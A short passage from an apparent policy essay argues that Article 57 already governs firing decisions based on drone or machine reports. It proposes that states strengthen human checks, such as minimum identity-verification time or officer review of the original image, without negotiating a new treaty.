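Extending the treaty to every system that informs an attack would make agreement even less likely, and inspectors would struggle to check software that looks like an ordinary map. Article 57 already covers the decision to fire based on a drone's report, whether a person or a machine produced it. States could strengthen that duty without a new treaty by setting a minimum time for checking a person's identity, or by requiring the officer to see the original picture before approving an attack.
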